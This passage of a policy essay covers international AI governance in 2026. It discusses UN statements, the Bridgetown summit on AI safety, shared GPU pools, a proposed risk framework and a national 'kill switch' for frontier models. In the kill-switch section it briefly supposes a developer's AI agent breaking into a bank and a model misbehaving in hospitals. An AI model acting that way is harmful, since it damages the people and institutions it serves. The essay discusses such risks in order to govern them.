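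Governments would be harder to persuade to accept a similar bargain on AI. Few of them needed a bomb, but nearly all want capable AI in hospitals, schools and businesses, so they would lose far more by giving it up. Rules for frontier AI need not copy the NPT, however. Nuclear inspectors mostly visit countries without weapons, whereas AI inspectors would have to start with the countries that have the most advanced developers. The rules would repeat the NPT's inequality if they let existing developers continue but barred new ones.

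### What governments asked for in September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of governments outside the Western AI powers and China.

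| Government | What its representative wanted |
|---|---|
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI, and faster progress towards it |
| South Africa | An African stake in the rules, and more benefit from the continent's minerals |
| DR Congo | A fund to build countries' AI capacity, and support for the Global Dialogue |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
| South Korea | A "Global AI Hub" so that every country gets AI's basic benefits |
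| India | Each country's right to develop its own models and strategy |
| Nigeria | More attention to AI's uses in health, education and farming, and less fear |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance, and limited liability for companies operating with AI agents |

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that his government took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Pakistan has long experience of this argument, since it refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested its own bomb in 1998.

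A slowdown could amount to gatekeeping, depending on how governments designed it. If only the leading developers paused, countries behind them would have more time to catch up. But if every country had to stop at its present level, the leaders would keep their advantage. Tighter limits on chips and on foreign access to models during the pause would have much the same effect. A country that supports a pause could reasonably ask for a promise of access in return.

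The two African governments that mentioned minerals were hinting at another kind of bargaining power. DR Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but cobalt is used mainly in batteries, so withholding it would hurt carmakers more than AI developers.

The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reports that Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, wanted small island states included from the outset. He warned that access to the technology would mean little to countries unable to use and maintain it.

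These governments disagree on an alternative to the leaders' rules. Türkiye wants a convention, Argentina wants hardly any rules, and India wants to be free to choose. The follower in the example knew that it preferred rule B, but these governments would first have to agree on what B is, which makes it easier for a leader to win them over one at a time. China already courts many of them with training courses and its new AI organisation.

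### Bridgetown: a small state as champion

Barbados, a country of fewer than 300,000 people, tried to bring these demands together. On 23 November 2026, Mottley and Guterres hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety.

Barbados has no frontier developer and no market that a large company would mind losing, so its leadership had to be entrepreneurial. But Mottley was already well known for the Bridgetown Initiative, her campaign to change how poor countries pay for climate disasters. The World Bank has since begun letting some countries pause debt repayments after a disaster. Barbados also chairs the Climate Vulnerable Forum, which has 77 members, according to Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), a fact-check of the two hosts' remarks to reporters. The UN supplied officials, publicity and a claim to speak for every country.

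The organisers had expected about 150 people, in person or by video. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports that more than 250 took part, from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. Ministers from Norway and Finland were due to attend, along with a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The hosts left military AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated text that anyone could block.

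#### The call to action

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also called for stronger institutions to handle AI risks. Mottley said they also called for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the summit had taken up the Finnish-Norwegian call.

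Mottley argued for combining investment with safety because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, quoted before the summit. A scientific brief that the UN panel published the day before found that AI models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A developer in California is unlikely to find those faults unless someone who speaks the language tests the model.

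#### Shared computing

The participants proposed giving every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly fund the pools.

Sharing chips makes economic sense for countries that need many of them only occasionally. Suppose ten countries each need 1,000 GPUs for five weeks a year, to test models or adapt them to local languages. They could take turns using the same 1,000 GPUs instead of buying 10,000 that would sit idle about 90% of the time.

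Taking turns would not work if all ten needed the chips at once, for example during a cyberattack on the whole region. The host country could also favour its own users. Regional pools would make poorer countries less dependent on renting from foreign companies, but would not free them from American export controls.

Money is the more immediate obstacle. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity with a target of $3 billion. If 130 developing countries shared it equally, each would get about $23 million. The whole fund would be less than a tenth of what the European Union hopes to raise for seven large data centres.

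#### A framework within a year

Guterres asked member states to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford to do all this themselves. But he also told reporters that the call from Bridgetown was for governments to "begin discussions" on the framework, which they could do by holding a single meeting.

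Gill said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. That makes the framework easier for countries to accept, but also easier to ignore. An AFP report in The Express Tribune describes international AI regulation as little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, and the UN had not chosen his successor when he spoke.

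A voluntary framework could still have a lasting effect on countries with no AI testing body, because they have no existing system to replace. They may use the first workable template to train inspectors and choose what companies must report, and changing it later would be expensive. Rule A lasted for the same reason. The UN would be competing with British testing software, Chinese training courses and American technology packages, so it might achieve more by releasing an adequate framework in 2027 than by waiting until 2030 to release an excellent one.

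#### The kill switch

Mottley wanted customers to have rights as well as help. She agreed that a frontier developer should pay for the damage if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that Barbados should have a "kill switch", a means of blocking the developer's models in an emergency, and said that this should be a condition of sale.

A kill switch would protect Barbados if a model used by its own hospitals or ministries misbehaved, but it would not stop an agent attacking from a computer in another country. Barbados would have trouble getting a large company to accept the condition, because the company could stop selling there. The leaders of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) have agreed to set up a commission to advise on a regional approach to AI. Companies would find a joint demand from CARICOM's members harder to ignore, though their combined market would still be small.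 If the EU adopted the same condition, developers might build the switch once and offer it everywhere.

### Is it better to start small?

The usual defence of unequal drafting is that it is faster. The G7 agreed its code of conduct for AI developers about five months after the Hiroshima summit. The UN agreed in principle to set up a scientific panel in September 2024 but took 17 months to appoint its members, and the panel does not make rules. A government that expects dangerous models to arrive soon has good reason to begin with the few countries that can do something about them.

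Governments left out of the drafting may refuse to comply later. This happened with cybercrime. The Council of Europe completed the Budapest Convention in 2001, after talks that included the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. India has stayed out, partly because it had no role in the drafting. Russia campaigned for a rival treaty at the UN, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. By then the Budapest Convention, though drafted by a limited group of countries, had more than 70 members and had helped police exchange evidence for two decades.

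How much it matters that a country refuses an AI rule depends on the rule. For now, a country without advanced developers can do little to undermine a rule on training frontier models. It can do more harm by hosting data centres for companies that want to avoid inspections, or by not reporting an incident that others need to know about. Small groups of countries therefore have a strong case for starting with tests of frontier models, and a weaker one for designing an incident-reporting system alone.

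A founding group could also give the rule an expiry date, as the NPT originally had. The follower would not necessarily get rule B this way, since B is worth only 1 to it after the losses from switching, compared with 2 for A. But it could ask for something else in return for renewing A, such as computing power, and should insist on receiving this before signing.

The next test may come in November 2027, when Burnham wants G20 leaders to accept his Manchester Compact and the year Guterres gave member states runs out. The African Union has a seat in the G20, but CARICOM does not. Consulting Barbados on the draft might take British officials a few weeks, and the text would be much easier to change then than after other governments had built their testing bodies around it.
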